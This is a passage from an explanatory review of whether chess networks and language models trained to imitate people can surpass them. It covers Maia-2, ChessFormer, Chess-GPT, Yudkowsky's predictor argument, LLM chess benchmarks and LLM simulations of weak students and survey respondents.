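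On this evidence, Maia-3 conditioned on a low rating keeps the basic computation but uses less of the specialised part. More than half of the shift for knight forks occurs between ratings 700 and 1100, so the weakest conditions differ most. These measurements record each head's effect on a move's final score, so they cannot distinguish a head that computes less from one whose output has less effect later in the network. The Maia-2 experiments were meant to make that distinction. The measurements do show that conditioning affects computation well before the network's last step.

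Leela's late layers sometimes drop a winning move that earlier layers had found. Sandmann and colleagues report that in 97.0% of such puzzles, Leela's own evaluator rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela played. Dropping the correct move is a mistake, because Leela's training would have rewarded it. Maia-2's training, by contrast, rewards a blunder whenever most players at the given rating would make it. When Maia-2 blunders at a low rating, it is usually doing what it was trained to do, and the interventions recover a move that its training taught it not to play in that situation.

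### How far the interventions reach

Both studies show that a model can have more skill than it displays when its input indicates a weak player. That input was a bad opening in Chess-GPT and an explicit low rating in Maia-2. Interventions that offset its effect improved the models' moves, with the trained network left unchanged or changed only in its last layer.

Neither study shows skill beyond that of the training players. With the skill vector added, the larger Chess-GPT network scored 72.3% from the normal starting position against an opponent that Karvonen rates at about 1300. That score implies a rating near 1470, about 200 points below the average player in the network's training games, although the two rating scales differ. The same intervention on a rating-capped network such as ChessFormer 1000 could test whether a model can exceed the players it learned from. The skill vector would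 have to come from the stronger and weaker players below the cap, and any gain would have to exceed what low temperature already provides.

For Maia-2, the design explains the limit. Every target was a move the network already predicted for players rated 2000 or above, and it learned from millions of positions in which such players chose the move themselves. The retrained layers brought its play at low ratings close to its own imitation of strong amateurs, but they had no better examples to learn from.

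## How far the chess results carry over to language models

Large language models begin their training much as chess networks do, by predicting what people produced, which for them is the next word or word fragment of a text. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued against the common conclusion that such a model can never become more capable than the people who wrote the text. His essay came out more than a year before the ChessFormer paper. In June 2024, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people debate the risks of AI, linked to both the paper and his essay.

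### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues that predicting the next word of all the text on the internet can take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, then the primes. A person can write such a line by choosing 83 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8051. The predictor is given 8051 first and has to find the factors. If the smaller prime always comes next, a network that cannot factor can do little better than spread its guesses over the 24 primes up to 89, for a loss of about 3.2. A network that can factor has a loss near zero. No known method is fast enough for large primes, so Yudkowsky does not expect a language model to succeed, but any progress would still lower the loss.

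A less artificial case is the results section of a scientific paper. Predicting it from the earlier sections means working out how the experiment would turn out. People also spend hours writing texts that a network has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word. Yudkowsky sums this up by citing Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

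Yudkowsky's argument about mistakes is the closest to chess. A person can make an error without any insight into it, but predicting which error they will make requires knowing them well. He compares the predictor to an actress who plays a character by guessing the character's errors and performing them. She can guess correctly without being as error-prone as the character. He concludes that language models train on a harder task than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

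### Replies to the argument

Many of the commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted that learning to predict text need not stop at human ability, but they disagreed about what follows. One called it a type error to compare the model's task with the brain's. The brain also has to predict its input, this commenter argued, and predicting every signal that reaches the retina is as hard, in the limit, as predicting the internet. The tasks can be compared only at a stated level of performance, and people do theirs at a human level, which is far from perfect. Yudkowsky replied that he was arguing against a narrower claim, that training on human text gives a model no reason to learn abilities humans lack.

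Another commenter saw no reason to think that current network designs could ever predict that well, given realistic limits on their size and training data. A defender of the essay answered that its argument does not require perfect prediction, only that some abilities beyond the human level fit inside a network and that training might find them.

This objection matters because training aims for a low loss but may not reach it. With a fair die, for example, the best practical prediction gives each face one chance in six, for a loss of 1.79, and lowering the loss further would require calculating the throw. A network with limited capacity gains more by learning regular patterns and treating the rest as chance. Maia-3 seems to have done this with weak players, since its larger versions predict their moves hardly any better than its smaller ones do.

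A third reply restated the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that a model writing at length treats its own output as human text, so each mistake takes it further from the text it learned to predict. The commenter's example was a chess game in which ChatGPT wrongly wrote that a queen had been captured, then built on the error until its moves made no sense. Chess-GPT shows that this need not happen, since nearly all its moves are legal even in games that aren't in its training data. Bad moves did affect its later play, but mostly by making it play like a weaker player.

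By 2024, one reviewer on the essay's page considered the question largely academic because developers were also training language models on synthetic data and human feedback.

### The part of the argument that chess tests

Yudkowsky's argument is about what the training loss rewards, whereas the chess experiments measure what networks learned. A grandmaster may think for ten minutes about a move that a network has to predict in one pass, so, as in the prime-number example, the loss rewards a network that finds the move much faster than the grandmaster did. Maia-3 has not fully learned to do this, since Stockfish's evaluations considerably improved its predictions of the strongest players' moves.

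ChessFormer 1000 outplayed the people it learned from, but it did not need to understand positions better than they do. At low temperature it takes a majority vote of their moves, which requires only an estimate of how often players choose each one. Yudkowsky's actress would have her extra skill even while playing a weak character perfectly. A chess network like her would play weakly at temperature 1, and its results there would not show whether it had extra skill. The gain at low temperature therefore neither confirms nor refutes his argument.

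Zhang and colleagues likewise claim only that a model can remove errors, not that it gains new abstract reasoning. Their theory assumes that a model is tested under the same conditions it was trained in. They note that extending the theory to reasoning, or to problems that combine known skills in new ways, would require dropping that assumption.

Maia-2 resembles the actress more closely, because when it is set to a low rating, its activations still represent threats that it fails to act on. But it also learned from strong players, who notice those threats. To support the essay's claim, a network would have to train only on weak players' games and still represent what those players regularly overlook.

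### Low temperature in reading comprehension

Zhang and colleagues also tested low temperature on language models. They ran pretrained models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters at several temperatures on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They scored each answer by exact match with the reference answer, by F1 (which gives credit for overlapping words), and by whether another language model, Llama 3.1, judged the two equivalent. They report that lower temperatures improved performance, as they had in chess.

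This is a much weaker test than the chess experiment. The researchers did not limit the training text to writers below some level of reading ability, and they did not compare the model's scores with those of the writers. The result shows that low temperature helps a model use what it learned, but not that the model surpasses its sources. It is like finding that ChessFormer plays better at a temperature of 0.001 than at 1 without knowing the rating cap on its training games.

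Low temperature would help with short answers even without disagreement among writers. Suppose a correct answer is five word fragments long and the model gives each correct fragment a probability of 90%. Sampling at temperature 1 produces the answer 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, while greedy decoding produces it every time. The remaining 10% could come from writers' errors or from the model's imperfect training, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

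Voting is also harder to define for text. A chess move has one standard notation, but an answer can be worded in many ways. If a model gives 15% probability to each of three wordings of the correct answer and 20% to a single wrong answer, the most likely wording is wrong, although the correct answer has 45% in total. The Llama judge recognises different wordings when it scores an answer, but it does not combine their probabilities when the model chooses one.

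Most writing has no single right answer, and the most common phrase in an essay may be dull, whereas the popular move in chess is often sound. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that a language model learns a distribution that depends on its input, so calling the model the average of the internet confuses that distribution with the samples people usually see. The paper attributes bland output mainly to choices such as low temperature, training that favors generic phrasing and uniform assistant prompts.

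### Language models playing chess

Language models have also played chess, with uneven results. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model from September 2023, played by continuing game transcripts, and informal tests put its rating at around 1750.

Later tests of chat and reasoning models found much weaker play. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best model reached a rating of 758 against an engine calibrated to Chess.com, which uses a different scale from the Lichess ratings given for most of the networks. Models without a reasoning stage struggled to score above 50% against an opponent that moved at random. Thirty-five models scored zero against the random opponent, and they lost every game by failing to follow instructions, for example by making too many invalid actions. In *ChessArena* (2025), no language model won a single game against Maia 1100, including OpenAI's reasoning model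 o3. These results are for models available in 2025, and newer ones may well play better.

Part of the weakness is in keeping track of the game. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) gave models a position and one to five legal moves and asked for the resulting position. All the models, whether or not they had been tuned to follow instructions, did poorly at this and at choosing the better of two candidate moves. The paper attributes the limited gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, to these gaps.

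Language models seem to play better when they get help with the rules. In ChessArena, a version of the language model Qwen3-8B adapted for chess had a blitz rating of 1776 with a list of legal moves and 1472 without one. Each rating comes from only 16 games, and the 95% intervals overlap slightly.

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions with written explanations. Only 38% of its moves were legal, and it wrongly announced checkmate in 28 of 100 test positions. Further training and reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves to 61% and eliminated the false checkmates, but the quality of its moves did not improve. Chess-GPT, with about 50 million parameters to Qwen's 14 billion, almost always plays legal moves. It was trained on a single prediction task, using 16 million games. A language model's general ability does not seem to make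 up for the lack of such training.

These results make it hard to tell whether prompting a language model to play like a stronger or weaker person changes its chess, because a loss caused by illegal moves is weak evidence that the model was imitating a beginner. Text-completion models are better suited to testing this. Game files often list the players' ratings above the moves, and a model trained on such files could use them much as Maia-2 uses its rating input. A fair test would change only the listed ratings, keep the position and temperature fixed, and grade the moves with an engine. The closest evidence so far comes from Chess-GPT, which never saw ratings but played much worse after a random opening.

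### Imitating people of limited proficiency

Outside chess, researchers have often asked language models to imitate weak performers, usually students, in order to try out test questions or teaching software without recruiting real pupils. Chess networks readily make a beginner's mistakes when given a beginner's rating, but language models often make too few.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) shows how large the gap can be between prompted models and the people they are meant to imitate. Models took a reading test after being prompted to answer as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11, who might not always answer correctly. Real pupils averaged 68.7%, while the prompted models scored almost perfectly. Random guessing averaged 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' spread than the models' was.

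A similar pattern appears even without a role to play. Kochmar (2025) and co-authors gave 11 models 489 questions from a national test of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. They used item response theory, which places people and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

This is the Elo formula on another scale, with the question in place of the opponent. Strong general-purpose models placed above the average pupil in every grade. Some weaker models came close to the average, but the researchers consider the similarity incidental.

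A model can also match how many mistakes people make without making the same kinds of mistakes. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) summarizes research finding that when models write wrong options for multiple-choice mathematics questions, the options are mathematically valid but miss pupils' actual misconceptions. In *SWIM* (2026), a study of simulated student essays, a prompted model roughly matched weak writers' overall rate of grammatical errors, but mainly through spelling and capitalisation mistakes, and its sentences were much simpler than theirs. Models trained on essays graded by proficiency reproduced the sentence structure better, but their writing was still too polished on the surface.

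*StudentSim* (2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which a capable model asked to play a partly informed learner writes fluently but unreliably because its habits of reasoning and helpfulness override the description of the learner. Teachers in one study it cites found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one reply to the next. *Playing Dumb* cites work suggesting that simulated novices may keep an expert's reasoning, including *LLMs are too smart to be average* (Guo et al., 2026). The accuracy of the imitation varies with the model and the proficiency scale.

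The paper on multiple-choice questions also cites a more positive result, a study in which models showed graded levels of proficiency from prompting alone. *PS²* (2026) finds that prompts give limited and sometimes inconsistent control. Its method trains a separate model to make the kinds of errors students make, uses that model as the lower end of a scale, and adjusts the simulated student's level within the scale. This is closer to Maia-2, which learned what weak play looks like from millions of moves labelled with ratings, whereas an instruction to act like a beginner supplies no such examples.

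Later training may also make it harder for models to imitate people. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, report that it gives models a strong tendency to stay in the helpful-assistant role even when instructed to leave it. They compare a model's scores for the next word under the requested role with its scores under the default prompt, then amplify the difference. Karvonen's skill vector similarly amplified a difference, but inside the network.

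*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of models, each made up of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained model, which has also learned to act as an assistant. The models had to reproduce Americans' answers to 59 survey questions about the economy, so the task tested how well they imitate opinions, not limited skill. In emulation, the model answered many times as an individual respondent, while in estimation it stated what percentage of people would choose each answer.

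The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, which is the share of responses that would have to change to match them. Spreading responses evenly across the options gives a distance of 0.271.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
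| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The post-trained models emulated people worse than an even spread of answers would, but two of the three estimated the percentages better than their base versions did. They can roughly estimate how people answer but cannot reproduce the variety of a group's answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an assistant plays every respondent as the same character. They also allow a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes output less random. Even at temperature 1.5, the post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, measured by shared word pairs.

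### What makes language models different

Chess skill can nearly be captured by a single rating, and much of the evidence on averaging depends on that. A rating cap of 1000 removes nearly everyone who plays well, but no cap could remove expert writers in the same way, because a writer may be expert in one subject and ignorant in another. Suppose 50 pharmacists and 950 other people write about whether two drugs are safe together. All the pharmacists are right, 100 of the others are right by luck, and 300 repeat the same misconception. The misconception then outnumbers the right answer by 300 to 150, and lowering the temperature makes a model trained on this text even more likely to repeat it. A prompt that suggests a pharmacist is writing could reverse this, so the prompt may matter more than the temperature for language models.

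Language models' answers are also harder to check than chess moves. Stockfish can grade any chess move, but the reading test and the survey study both relied partly on a language model as judge. In the survey study, the judge's agreement with an expert was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Researchers also cannot tell whom the model has outperformed without a rating for each writer.

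The chess networks are small, with 50 million parameters in ChessFormer and 79 million in the largest Maia-3. A much larger network might learn skills that improve prediction but that small networks miss, so not finding them in chess is weak evidence about the largest language models. The small benefit of size in Maia-3 also may not carry over, because text includes passages, such as proofs and experimental results, where better reasoning would lower the loss much further.

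ChessFormer and Maia play directly from their predictions of human moves, but developers train most chatbots further on human feedback. Zhang and colleagues set this training aside by assuming that a model's knowledge and abilities come from learning to predict. They proved that sampling at temperature 1 cannot beat the best source, but the proof does not apply after further training, because the model's output no longer follows the mixture of its sources. If a chatbot outperforms the average writer, the gain could come from averaging, from the feedback or from the role it was trained to play. Comparing matched models with and without this training, as in the survey study, could help separate these causes, but developers of the largest models do not release the base versions.
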